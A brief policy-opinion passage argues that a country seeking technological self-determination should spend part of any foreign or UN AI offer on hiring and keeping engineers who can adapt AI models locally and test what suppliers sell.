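Engineers who can adapt AI models for local use and test what foreign suppliers are selling would probably be useful to a country that cares about self-determination. Such a country should therefore put part of any offer, whether from Washington, Beijing or the UN, into hiring and keeping them.
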